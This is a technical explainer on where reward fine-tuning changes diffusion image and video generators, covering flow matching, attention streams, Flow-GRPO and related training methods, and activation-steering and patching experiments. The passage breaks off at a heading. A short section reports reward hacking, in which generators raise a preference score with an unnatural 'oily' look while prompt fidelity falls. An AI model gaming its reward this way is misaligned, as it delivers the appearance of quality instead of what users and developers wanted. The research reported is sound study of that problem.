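# Where reward fine-tuning changes an image generator: denoising steps, layers and attention pathways

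## How an image generator works and how a reward changes it

Reward fine-tuning is a late stage in training an image or video generator. Developers start with a generator that already turns written prompts into pictures, choose an automatic measure of picture quality, such as legible lettering or predicted human preference, and adjust the generator until its pictures score higher. The generator is called the base model before this stage and the reward-tuned model after it. The reward gain is the difference between their mean scores on the same prompts and the same starting noise. The generator is a neural network, often with billions of weights, that runs dozens of times to make one picture. The gain could therefore arise in a few of those runs or in all of them, and in a few layers or throughout the network.

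### From noise to an image

Most current generators work on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, which a separate network converts to and from pixels. To train a generator by flow matching, developers take the latent x₀ of a training picture and an equally large array of random noise ε, and mix the two:

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε

The noise level t runs from 0, the clean picture, to 1, pure noise. As t rises, the mixture xₜ moves in a straight line from the picture x₀ to the noise ε, with velocity ε − x₀. The network receives xₜ, t and the prompt, and is trained to predict that velocity by minimizing the squared error. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) built Stable Diffusion 3 this way in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*. SD3.5-M, a later model in the same open family, has 2.2 billion parameters and is the base model in much of the research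 on where reward fine-tuning acts.

Making a new picture reverses the process. The sampler draws pure noise at t = 1, obtains a velocity v from the network, and moves the latent a short way to a lower noise level s:

xₛ = xₜ + (s − t)·v

It repeats this update, called a denoising step, until t reaches 0. SD3.5-M normally takes 40 steps, and the early ones are the noisiest. A single long step would not work, even though the training lines are straight, because a very noisy latent could have come from many different pictures and the network can only learn the average of their velocities. At t = 1, that average leads to a blurred mean of everything that fits the prompt. As the noise decreases, fewer pictures remain possible and the prediction gets sharper. At any step, the velocity also gives an estimate of the finished picture, xₜ − t·v, which some training methods use.

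Older diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 predict the noise instead of the velocity, and mix picture and noise in different proportions. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, point out that once the latent is rescaled, both kinds of model follow the same sampling rule, in which each step adds the network output times the change in noise level. Training methods for one kind therefore carry over to the other fairly easily.

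### Blocks, streams and attention

The network in SD3.5-M is a diffusion transformer. It cuts the latent into small patches and represents each patch as a vector called an image token. Frozen language encoders turn the prompt into text tokens. For a 1024 by 1024 pixel image, Stable Diffusion 3 handles 4,096 image tokens and 333 text tokens. All the tokens pass through a stack of blocks. Each block adds to every token a vector computed from the other tokens (attention), then a vector computed from that token alone. The token vectors inside the network are the model's activations. They change with the prompt and the denoising step, while the weights stay fixed after training.

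In attention, each token has a query, a key and a value. The better one token's query matches another token's key, the more weight the second token's value gets. The first token then receives a weighted average of all tokens' values, with weights that sum to one.

Esser and colleagues gave text and image tokens separate weights because they considered the two conceptually quite different, so the network has a text stream and an image stream. The streams meet in joint attention, where every token attends to all tokens in both streams. According to *Generative Models* (2026), the combined sequence then splits back into two updated streams, which pass to the next block. In *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing*, Shin, Hwang and colleagues (2025) divide joint attention into four pathways: image tokens attending to image tokens, image to text, text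 to image, and text to text. In the Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 models they examined, the image-to-image pathway holds the spatial layout, and the image-to-text pathway ties words to regions of the picture. Each token's attention weights sum to one across both streams, so an image token that attends more to the prompt attends less to the picture.

The network computes its velocity from the image stream alone, so a change in the text stream can alter the picture only by reaching the image tokens through attention. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) uses this to trace the route of the reward gain.

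Older networks, and some video models such as Wan2.1, use cross-attention instead. A separate operation passes information from text tokens to image tokens, and none passes from image to text. Block designs also vary. SD3.5-M adds an extra image-only attention operation in its first 13 blocks. FLUX.1-dev, with about 12 billion parameters, has 19 two-stream blocks followed by 38 in which text and image tokens share one set of weights. A result about "block 15" or "the text stream" in one model may therefore have no exact counterpart in another.

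### Guidance

At each step most samplers run the network twice, once with the prompt (the conditional pass) and once with an empty prompt (the unconditional pass). This is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, made possible by randomly withholding the condition during training, so that one network learns both tasks. The sampler then exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes:

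v = v(empty) + w·(v(prompt) − v(empty))

Ho and Salimans write the same rule with w smaller by one. With w = 4.5, a usual setting for SD3.5-M, the formula is 4.5·v(prompt) − 3.5·v(empty). Guidance therefore multiplies any change that fine-tuning makes to the conditional velocity by 4.5, and the same change to the unconditional velocity by −3.5. FLUX.1-dev does not need this calculation because its developers trained it to imitate guided output in a single pass.

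### The rewards

Four rewards recur in this research. PickScore and HPSv2.1 are neural networks trained on people's choices between pictures made for the same prompt, and they predict such preferences. For OCR accuracy, software reads the text in the picture and compares it with the text that the prompt requested. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines this reward as 1 − (edits ÷ length), with a minimum of zero, where "edits" is the smallest number of character changes that turns the rendered text into the requested text. GenEval uses an object detector to check whether a picture matches a prompt such as "a photo of a bench left of a bear". As a training reward, it gives partial credit. According to *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026), the released code averages separate credits for each object's count, colour and position, and the credit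 for position is all or nothing.

| Reward | Base model and method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | SD3.5-M, Flow-GRPO | 21.72 | 23.31 |
| OCR accuracy | SD3.5-M, Flow-GRPO | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| GenEval | SD3.5-M, Flow-GRPO | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| HPSv2.1 | FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | 0.304 | 0.372 |

Different rewards use scales that aren't comparable, so researchers usually express an intervention's effect as a share of the full gain that fine-tuning produces on the same reward.

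### Three ways to train on a reward

Policy-gradient methods need only a score for each finished picture. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats denoising as a chain of decisions, each of which selects the next latent given the prompt, the step and the current latent. If each step includes some random noise, the next latent is drawn from a Gaussian distribution, so its probability is easy to compute, although the probability of the whole picture is not. The paper's algorithm, DDPO, makes the steps that led to high-scoring pictures more probable. The reward can be anything that returns a number, such as the picture's compressed file size. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO are also policy-gradient methods.

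Preference methods train a model on pairs of pictures. In Diffusion-DPO (Wallace et al., 2024), each pair has one chosen and one rejected picture for the same prompt, and the model learns to favour the chosen picture over the rejected one more strongly than the base model does. The choice can come from people or from reward scores. For their comparison runs, Liu and colleagues generated a group of pictures for each prompt and used the highest-scoring as the chosen picture and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.

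Backpropagation methods require a differentiable reward, so that its gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the score. DRaFT, introduced in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023), carries this gradient back through the sampler to update the model's weights. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, backpropagating through only the last denoising step improved the reward most for a given amount of computing time. An earlier method, ReFL, stops the sampler at a random late step, predicts the finished image, scores that prediction and backpropagates from the score. In both methods, every denoising step uses the same weights, so an update computed at the end of sampling also changes the early steps.

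Comparisons between the families do not agree well. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Xue and colleagues found that online preference training raised the HPSv2.1 score only from a base of 0.239 to 0.241, while DDPO reached 0.297, ReFL 0.357 and DanceGRPO 0.365. On SD3.5-M, however, Liu and colleagues found online preference training second only to Flow-GRPO. Clark and colleagues raised an aesthetic score more than 200 times faster with backpropagation than with DDPO.

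The choice of family may also affect where a model changes. In *Reward Score Matching*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) wrote many of these methods as versions of one objective and found that they differ mainly in how they estimate the direction of improvement at each step. Estimates from reward gradients are badly biased at the noisiest steps, while estimates from scores alone are unbiased but become erratic at the cleanest steps. Nearly all the direct evidence on where models change comes from models trained with policy gradients, including all eight that Meral and colleagues examined, so it may not hold for the other two families.

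### One Flow-GRPO update

A flow-matching sampler is deterministic once the starting noise is fixed, so a policy gradient has no probabilities to raise. Liu and colleagues therefore add fresh noise at every step during training and remove slightly more of the predicted noise to compensate, which keeps the spread of latents at each noise level the same. Each step becomes a draw from a Gaussian, with its centre set by the network and its width controlled by a fixed schedule, σ = 0.7·√(t/(1 − t)). Zhang and Liu stress that, because the schedule is fixed, the model cannot learn to search more widely on a prompt where all its attempts fail.

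An update begins with a prompt, say a sign that should read "Bakery". The current model makes 24 pictures for it, in 10 denoising steps each instead of the usual 40. The pictures are rough, but Liu and colleagues found that they rank well enough to learn from, and training ran more than four times faster. The reward then scores each picture, and the algorithm converts the scores into advantages:

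advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

In a group of four pictures with rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If all the pictures score the same, the group provides no training signal.

For each step of each picture, the algorithm next divides the step's probability under the current weights by its probability under the weights that produced it, and multiplies this ratio by the picture's advantage. Training raises the sum of these products, which makes the steps of good pictures more likely and those of bad pictures less likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push any ratio far from one in a single round. All the steps of a picture receive the same advantage because the reward is given only at the end. Training therefore doesn't record which steps contributed to the score, and researchers have to find that out afterwards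 by experiment.

Finally, a KL penalty charges the model for departing from the base model. Since both models use the same noise at each step, the penalty reduces to a weighted squared difference between their velocities:

KL = (Δt/2)·(σ(1 − t)/(2t) + 1/σ)²·‖v(tuned) − v(base)‖²

Here Δt is the length of the step. With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, the weight is roughly 1.6·Δt·(1 − t)/t. For steps of equal length, the penalty on the same difference in velocity is 81 times as large at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9, so it restricts changes to the early steps far less than changes to the late ones. Liu and colleagues multiply the penalty by 0.04 for OCR and GenEval and by 0.01 for PickScore.

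The update usually goes into a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. The original weight matrix W stays frozen, and training fits two thin matrices A and B, so a layer with input x computes Wx + BAx. Flow-GRPO's LoRA for SD3.5-M has rank 32, so BA can change each layer's output along at most 32 independent directions. This LoRA has 18.8 million parameters, less than 1% of the model.

DanceGRPO uses the same group comparison but starts all pictures for a prompt from the same noise and skips a random 40% of the denoising steps when it updates the model. By default it also omits the KL penalty, which Xue and colleagues found to make little difference. The public DanceGRPO version of FLUX.1-dev is a full fine-tune, with no LoRA. Newer methods train faster than both DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists TempFlow-GRPO at 0.97 on GenEval after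 3,800 training steps, compared with 0.95 after 5,600 for Flow-GRPO. Researchers still usually use Flow-GRPO's released checkpoints to study what the training changed.

### Reward hacking

A reward only approximates what its designers care about, so a model can raise its score without improving what the reward was meant to measure. This is called reward hacking. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes it as using shortcuts that raise the reward while true perceptual quality falls, and considers visual generators more prone to it than language models.

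In DanceGRPO, Xue and colleagues trained generators on HPSv2.1 alone and got pictures with a visibly unnatural, "oily" look. On FLUX.1-dev, the HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.304 to 0.372, while GenEval, which was not used in training, fell from 0.659 to 0.561. When they added a second reward for how well the picture matched the prompt, HPSv2.1 reached only 0.343, but the pictures looked more natural and GenEval rose to 0.687. The damage depends on the base model, since training on HPSv2.1 alone raised GenEval on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 0.421 to 0.521. Other side effects, such as a loss of variety between pictures, are harder to notice in a single image.

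### Three meanings of "where"

The claim that reward fine-tuning "acts in the text stream" could refer to weights, activations or the reward gain, and each meaning requires different evidence.

Subtracting the base model's matrices from the tuned model's shows where the weights changed. The result partly reflects which matrices the developers chose in advance to receive a LoRA. The size of a weight change is also a poor guide to its effect, because a large change does little if the layer's inputs seldom point in the directions the change acts on.

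To compare activations or outputs, researchers run the base and fine-tuned models on the same noisy latent and prompt, then compare the results block by block or step by step. A weight change in one block can also change the activations in later blocks. For example, if training altered only the weights that compute the text tokens' keys and values in the fifth block, both the image and text streams would differ from the base model's from that block through to the output, because both image and text tokens attend to those keys and values.

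To find which of these differences produces the reward gain, researchers have to intervene. They add one part of the tuned model's change to the base model, or remove it from the tuned model, and measure what share of the gain the resulting model has. The answer can differ greatly from what a comparison of activations suggests. Meral and colleagues measured the average activation difference between tuned and base SD3.5-M models at every block output, then added those averages to the base model. This recovered 61.0% of the gain for a model tuned on PickScore, but only 21.5% for one tuned on OCR accuracy.

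## How to find where a tuned model differs from its base

Researchers use five methods to locate the change that reward fine-tuning makes: measurement and four kinds of intervention.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Weights, activations or velocities of both models | Size and direction of the difference at each place | The models differ there |
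| Adding one part | The base model and one piece of the tuned model's change | Share of the gain produced | The piece is sufficient for that share |
| Replacing one part | The tuned model, with one piece set back to base values | Share of the gain left | The piece is necessary for the share lost |
| Fitting one part afresh | The base model, with the tuned model's outputs as a target | Share of the gain that the fitted change produces | Some change confined to that part can produce that share |
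| Retraining one part | The base model, a reward and a limited set of trainable steps or weights | Reward reached | Training limited in this way can reach that reward |

### Measuring differences

Comparing weights requires only the two saved models and no prompts, but the result is easy to misread. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared language models before and after reward or preference training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights differed by at most 0.00001, which the paper counted as unchanged. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes this mainly to rounding. The 16-bit number format in which such models run loses any update smaller than about 1/256 of the weight, and reward training uses very small learning rates. For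 example, an update of 0.000003 to a weight of 0.01 leaves the rounded weight unchanged, because the threshold is about 0.00004. A difference of zero therefore means that training changed a weight little or not at all.

Activation differences between the tuned and base models carry over from one block to the next. To avoid counting the same change twice, Meral and colleagues measured the average difference one block at a time, adding each block's average to the base model before measuring the next.

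The velocity is the network's output, so a difference there will affect the picture, but it may contribute little to the reward gain. In *NormGuard*, Pan, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained SD3.5-M on PickScore with Diffusion-DPO and two methods that weight the flow-matching error by reward, NFT and AWM. All three made the velocity vector 5% to 15% longer than the base model's at every denoising step. The researchers then shrank each velocity to the base model's length without changing its direction. The NFT model's PickScore stayed at 0.869 on their scale, against 0.768 for the base model, so the extra length contributed almost nothing to the gain. When HPSv2 was the reward, the same correction lowered the NFT model's score from 0.308 to 0.300, removing about two fifths of its gain over the base score of 0.289.

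Measurement is still useful for deciding where to intervene. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, studied how Stable Diffusion 1.5, without reward tuning, determines details that a prompt leaves open, such as the gender of "a person". They trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations to predict the gender in the final image, then picked the two to four self-attention layers where it did best. Steering those layers cut the distance between the generated gender mix and the target mix from 0.564 to 0.087. Fine-tuning them cut it only to 0.535, so a layer that suits one kind of intervention evidently may not suit another.

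### Adding a part and taking it away

Adding part of the tuned model's change to the base model tests whether that part is sufficient for the gain. Resetting the same part of the tuned model to its base values tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why the two tests can disagree. Suppose a tuned model spells correctly only because blocks 5 and 9 both changed. Removing either change from the tuned model destroys the gain, but adding either one alone to the base model achieves nothing, so a researcher who only adds parts will miss both blocks. If either change would have been enough, adding one produces the whole gain and removing one leaves the gain intact, so a researcher who only removes parts will miss both.

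Both situations occur in real networks. In *Meltdown*, Plattner, Paischer and colleagues (2026) studied a diffusion transformer that reconstructs 3D surfaces from a few hundred points. Moving the points slightly could break the surface into many disconnected pieces. The researchers replaced activations from a failing run, one at a time, with those from a healthy run, at 512 combinations of block, denoising step and layer type. Only replacing the cross-attention output of block 4 at the first step repaired the surface. Copying the faulty output into a healthy run did not cause the failure, so the output was necessary for the failing run to fail but not sufficient to cause the failure.

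The piece that a researcher adds can be a set of weights. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) calls this grafting. A mask γ has a 1 for each weight to copy from the tuned model and a 0 for each weight to leave as it was:

θ(grafted) = γ·θ(tuned) + (1 − γ)·θ(base)

If the model was tuned with a LoRA, researchers can also remove some of the directions in the update and measure how much of the gain remains. Meral and colleagues reduced each LoRA update from 32 directions to one, which kept 43.1% of the gain in PickScore and 62.8% of the gain in OCR accuracy.

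The piece can also be a set of activations, computed by one model and inserted into the other while both work on the same input. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) swaps activations between a base language model and a preference-tuned one, one layer at a time, and measures how much more probable the preferred answer becomes relative to the rejected one. Inserted activations carry the effects of every earlier weight change, so inserting the tuned model's final activations would reproduce its output completely, even if training had altered only the first layer. According to *Weight Patching* (2026), swapping activations shows where information takes effect during a run, but finding which weights hold the change requires swapping the weights.

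A replacement test on an image generator has to follow the sampler step by step. Meral and colleagues generated the image with the tuned model and, at each step, also ran the base model on the same noisy latent. They then replaced selected keys and values in the tuned model with those from the base model, and left everything else as the tuned model computed it. When they replaced the text keys and values that image tokens attend to, about a quarter of the gain remained on both OCR accuracy and PickScore.

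Replacement can understate how much a part matters. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components in language models that become active when a researcher disables the usual ones. In one case, they compensated for about 70% of the loss. Some components also work against the behaviour under study, so leaving them out can recover more than 100% of it. An all-or-nothing score, such as GenEval's for object position, shows no effect for a part that brings the model only halfway to success, whereas PickScore varies continuously.

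### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to a model's activations while it runs, with no change to its weights. Meral and colleagues add one to the output of each block. If h is the activation of token i at the output of block ℓ, the steered activation is

h̃(ℓ, i) = h(ℓ, i) + α·s(ℓ, stream, pass, bin)

The strength α is normally 1. There is a separate vector s for each combination of block, token stream (image or text), network pass (conditional or unconditional) and step bin (the early or late half of the denoising schedule). The vector doesn't depend on the prompt, the starting noise or the token's position, so every image token leaving block 7 in an early conditional pass receives the same addition. By contrast, a LoRA's addition, BAx, depends on the input x.

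SD3.5-M has 24 image-stream outputs and 23 text-stream outputs that can take a vector. Using separate vectors for the two passes and two step bins gives 188 vectors of 1,536 numbers each, or 288,768 numbers in total. FLUX.1-dev has a single pass, so its vectors don't need to be split by pass.

Some theory supports using the block output. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that a small weight update is, to a first approximation, equivalent to a shift in activations, and identifies the block output as an especially expressive place to apply such a shift. The approximation may break down when the update is large, so experiments are needed to tell whether fixed vectors can imitate a particular reward-tuned model.

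To find the vectors, Meral and colleagues train the steered base model to predict the same velocity as the tuned model:

L(s) = E‖v(base + s; xₜ, t, y) − v(tuned; xₜ, t, y)‖²

Here y is the prompt in a conditional pass and the empty prompt in an unconditional one, and E is the average over prompts, pictures, noise levels and passes. The loss penalizes only differences between the two models' outputs and includes no reward term.

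For the PickScore model, the procedure used pictures that the tuned model had made for 10,000 training prompts. Each update took 64 noisy latents, made by mixing fresh noise into those pictures at noise levels drawn at random from the sampler's 40. The tuned and base models each predicted a velocity for every latent, and the squared difference was backpropagated through the frozen base model to update only the vectors. The vectors started at the average activation differences and received 4,500 updates. The whole process, including the sampling, took 8.9 hours on one H100. The researchers used the reward only to choose the number of updates, based on the gain on separate validation prompts. For the PickScore model, choosing by the velocity loss would have given the same number.

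Different sets of fitted vectors can recover most of the gain. For the OCR model, a fit that started from zero gained 0.317, and one that started from the average differences gained 0.324. The cosine similarity between the two sets of vectors was only 0.33, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The size of a fitted vector at a given block is therefore weak evidence about what the tuned model does there.

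### One stream, two answers

For SD3.5-M tuned on PickScore with Flow-GRPO, the tuned model gains 1.560 points on 2,048 test prompts, and the full set of steering vectors produces a gain of 1.416. Meral and colleagues then tested parts of the set in two ways. They deleted every vector outside the chosen part from the finished set and, separately, fitted new vectors that could act only in that part.

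| Vectors in use | Cut from the full set | Fitted on their own |
|---|---|---|
| Image stream | +0.016 | +1.325 |
| Text stream | +1.310 | +1.343 |
| Conditional pass | +1.500 | +1.500 |

The middle column shows that the image stream contributes 1% of the tuned model's gain, measured by deleting vectors from a set that was already fitted. The last column shows that the image stream can produce 85% of the gain when new vectors are fitted for it and nothing else changes. The two figures don't conflict, because the first measures the stream's contribution within one fitted set and the second measures what it can do alone.

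Suppose a model's output moves by a + b, the target is 10, and either a or b alone could supply all of it. A joint fit might settle on a = 1 and b = 9. Deleting b then leaves 1, although fitting a alone would give 10. In the real network, the image and text streams interact instead of adding, but a joint fit likewise optimizes the image vectors only for use alongside the text vectors.

Guidance passes behave differently because each pass is a separate run of the network. Only the conditional vectors are present during a conditional pass, so the loss is a sum of independent terms, one for each pass and step bin. Fitting the conditional vectors alone therefore solves the same problem as fitting them within the full set. The results of the two procedures differ by at most 0.006 PickScore points for passes and step bins.

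The conditional vectors alone raise PickScore by 1.500, more than the full set's 1.416, while the unconditional vectors alone lower it by 1.335. Guidance subtracts the unconditional velocity, and the vectors for the two passes point in similar directions, so the unconditional vectors partly cancel the conditional ones, and removing them leaves a larger net change.

These shares cannot be added together, because the two streams, fitted separately, produce 85% and 86% of the tuned model's gain, well over 100% in total. A fit confined to the image stream also affects the text stream, because text tokens read from image tokens in the next block and can pass the change back. Neither column shows whether the tuned model relies on its own changes to the image stream. Meral and colleagues claim only that their vectors are sufficient. Replacement tests are needed to show whether the changes are necessary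 in the tuned model.

### Retraining with restrictions

Retraining uses the reward or the original preference data again, but restricts training to part of the model or the sampling process to test how much it can still achieve. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two of their language-model training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The restricted models did at least as well as the originals on all the tests reported, with an overall score of 72.2 against 69.8 on a set of mathematics problems. This is much stronger evidence than the weight comparison alone, because it shows that training can work without changing the other weights.

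Restricting training to certain denoising steps is harder to interpret. *MixGRPO* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) trained FLUX.1-dev on several preference rewards while computing updates from only four of the 25 steps. When those were always the earliest steps, HPSv2.1 rose from 0.313 to 0.354, and ImageReward, another predictor of human preference, rose from 1.088 to 1.580. When the four-step window moved to a random position at each update, HPSv2.1 reached 0.365 and ImageReward 1.513, so the better choice depends on the scorer. Because all steps share the same weights, each update also changes the model's behavior at steps outside the window. The experiment therefore shows which steps provide a useful training signal, but not at which steps the finished model's changes matter. Testing that requires switching the change on or off during sampling.

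### Controls for a fitted change

A fit with 288,768 adjustable numbers might raise PickScore only because any disturbance of the right size would. To test this, Meral and colleagues replaced each steering vector with a random one of equal length. PickScore fell by 4.704 points, three times as much as reward fine-tuning had raised it, so the vectors' direction matters, not just their size. Plattner and colleagues found something similar in their 3D model. Removing the twenty main directions in which the faulty activation differed from the healthy one repaired the surface with every random seed they tried. They did not get the same result by removing random directions, scaling the activation down or adding noise, all matched in magnitude.

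Random vectors are a weak baseline for fitted ones, though. A harder test is whether the fitting procedure could imitate any modest change to the weights equally well. Meral and colleagues made randomized copies of the PickScore and OCR models. In each LoRA layer, they kept the matrix A and replaced B with random numbers, scaled to 4.5 times B's original size so that the copy's velocity would differ from the base model's about as much as the tuned model's did. They then fitted steering vectors to the copies in the usual way.

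| Model to imitate | Velocity error removed, tuned model | Velocity error removed, randomized copy |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 86.5% | 44.0% |
| OCR accuracy | 68.8% | 32.6% |

Fixed vectors imitate the reward-tuned models about twice as well as they imitate random changes in the same layers. The PickScore comparison is cleaner than the OCR one because its random and tuned changes were nearly the same size. The squared difference in velocity from the base model was 0.957 times as large for the randomly changed copy as for the tuned model. For OCR the ratio was 1.586, so the larger size of the random change may explain some of the poorer fit. Fixed vectors can partly reproduce even a random update, so a velocity match of around 40% would not show that a fit had found anything specific to the reward.

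## How much of the gain a fixed shift reproduces

Meral and colleagues fitted steering vectors to eight public reward-tuned models, six for images and two for video. On the image models, the vectors produced 90.0% to 96.3% of the reward gain. This is surprising because a model tuned for OCR accuracy has to write "Forever Yours" for one prompt and "Jurassic Park Ferns" for another, while the vectors are the same for both. The words must come from the frozen base model, which still receives the prompt.

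| Base model | Training method and update | Reward | Full gain | Share from average differences | Share from fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | Flow-GRPO, LoRA | PickScore | 1.560 | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| SD3.5-M | Flow-GRPO without KL penalty, LoRA | PickScore | 1.693 | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| SD3.5-M | Flow-GRPO, LoRA | OCR accuracy | 0.344 | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| SD3.5-M | Flow-GRPO, LoRA | GenEval | 0.271 | 12.2% | 95.9% |
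| FLUX.1-dev | Flow-GRPO, LoRA | PickScore | 1.522 | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | DanceGRPO, all weights | HPSv2.1 | 0.054 | 79.0% | 96.3% |
| Wan2.1-1.3B (video) | GenRL, LoRA | HPSv3 | 1.309 | 59.3% | 111.9% |
| Wan2.2-5B (video) | VBVR-Pro, all weights | Puzzle score | 0.080 | 60.8% | 89.8% |

For the image models, the 95% intervals around the last column extend at most four points either way. Whether the original update was a LoRA or a full fine-tune seems to matter little, since one of the two full fine-tunes has the highest share of the gain reproduced of any image model. On SD3.5-M, the vectors contain 65 times fewer numbers than the LoRA. On FLUX.1-dev, they contain 0.47 million numbers, while the original update changed all 12 billion weights.

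The vectors work on prompts they were not fitted on. Vectors that started from zero and were fitted on only 64 distinct prompts raised OCR accuracy on 256 other prompts as much as vectors fitted on 10,000. The vectors also work at other sampler settings. Meral and colleagues fitted them at 40 denoising steps, a guidance scale of 4.5 and 512 by 512 pixels, then changed each setting for both the steered and the tuned model. With 20 or 28 steps, or guidance scales between 3 and 7, the PickScore vectors produced 90% to 96% of the tuned model's gain and the OCR vectors 85% to 101%. At 768 and 1024 pixels, the shares were 92% to 98%.

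The match also holds on two scorers that were not used in training. Tuning SD3.5-M on PickScore raised its HPSv2.1 score by 0.0407 and its ImageReward score by 0.388. Applying the steering vectors to the base model raised these scores by 0.0393 and 0.400.

Choosing the number of fitting updates by the velocity loss instead of the reward would have lowered the gain on validation prompts by 0.011 for the OCR model and 0.021 for the GenEval model. Both differences are within the margin of error, but the second would be about 8% of the GenEval gain.

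### The two video models

The evidence for video models is thinner. Meral and colleagues evaluated six public reward-tuned video models but could use only two. The other four showed no clear gain on the reward in question, and the share of a gain that a fixed shift reproduces is not meaningful when the gain is near zero.

The Wan2.1 model is a LoRA trained on HPSv3, a newer predictor of human preference, and on two scores from VideoAlign, a reward model for video. Its vectors, fitted on clips of 33 frames and tested on clips of 81, produced 111.9% of the HPSv3 gain, but only 87.5% of the gain in motion quality and 79.4% of the gain in how well the clip matches the prompt. A share above 100% is possible because the vectors are fitted to the tuned model's velocity, and the remaining error can raise a score as well as lower it. *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement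 Learning Guidance* describes a method that can overshoot a tuned model on purpose. It runs the base and tuned models together and combines their outputs, much as classifier-free guidance combines its two passes. The method improved reward-tuned models on preference scores, composition and text rendering.

The Wan2.2 model generates videos that solve visual puzzles, for example by drawing a red circle around the shape that continues a sequence, and fixed rules score the videos. The vectors reproduced 89.8% of the gain from reward training, with an interval from 76.2% to 105.6%. On types of puzzle that the training did not include, they reproduced 83.9%, but the interval runs from 52.7% to 123.7%, so the true share could be anything from about half the gain to all of it.

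### Why averaging recovers so much less

The usual way to make a steering vector is to average the difference between two sets of activations. For the OCR and GenEval models, vectors made this way recover less than a quarter of the gain, even though they are applied at the same places as the fitted ones.

The average of the tuned model's activation changes at one block is the constant closest to them in squared distance, but adding it may not reproduce the change in the picture. For example, training might raise one number in every token's activation by 10, with hardly any effect on the picture, and change a second number by +1 where a letter belongs and by −1 elsewhere. The average change is then 10 for the first number and 0 for the second, so adding it barely changes the picture. A constant fitted to the velocity would leave the first number unchanged and shift something else, perhaps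 a third number, that later blocks convert into letters in the right places.

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, put bounds on the loss for a related method. They multiply a language model's LoRA update by a strength s and approximate the new activation by a straight line in s:

h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + s·∂h/∂s(x, 0)

The slope depends on the input x, so they average it over a set of inputs to get a fixed vector. This vector has two sources of error. The straight-line error grows with s² and with the curvature of h. The mean squared error from averaging is at most L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between any two inputs and Q is the fastest rate at which the slope changes with the input. The fixed vector is therefore accurate when the update is small and has much the same effect on every prompt. In their tests on language models, the resulting vectors controlled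 behavior more accurately than earlier steering methods did. But the bounds cover only how closely the activations match, and a steered image generator can earn the reward without a close match.

Meral and colleagues took the fitted and averaged vectors apart to see which differences between them matter.

| Vectors added to base SD3.5-M | PickScore gain | OCR gain |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged | 0.952 | 0.074 |
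| Averaged, rescaled to the fitted vectors' lengths | 1.231 | 0.201 |
| Fitted | 1.416 | 0.325 |
| Fitted, rescaled to the averaged vectors' lengths | 1.123 | 0.157 |
| Part of the fitted vectors along the average | 0.920 | 0.078 |
| Part of the fitted vectors orthogonal to the average | 0.542 | 0.312 |

On PickScore, the averaged vectors point in roughly the right direction but are too short, and lengthening them closes more than half of the gap to the fitted result. On OCR accuracy, the part of the fitted vectors orthogonal to the average keeps 96% of their gain on its own. This part is small: in a shorter OCR fit that started from the average, the final vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with their starting point, so the orthogonal part was only about a quarter of their length. Nearly all of the OCR gain therefore comes from a minor component that a researcher looking at the largest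 average differences would miss. Length also matters somewhat for OCR, since rescaling the averaged vectors raised their gain from 0.074 to 0.201.

The velocities differ between the two rewards in the same way. In a separate test, the researchers averaged the LoRA's contribution to each block's output and added only that average to the base model. This closed 62.5% of the squared velocity gap to the PickScore model but only 30.8% of the gap to the OCR model. Fitted vectors closed 88.4% and 68.9%, respectively. The fitted vectors therefore leave almost a third of the velocity gap to the OCR model but still produce 94.4% of its reward gain, so much of what training changed in this model's output has little to do with OCR accuracy.

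Averaging recovered 59% to 79% of the gain in the five models scored by preference predictors. This may be because preference scores depend on a general look, which an average can capture, while OCR accuracy and GenEval measure something different for each prompt. The puzzle model does not fit this explanation, because its score also depends on the individual prompt and averaging still recovered 60.8% of its gain, though with a wide interval.

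### Other changes that ignore the prompt

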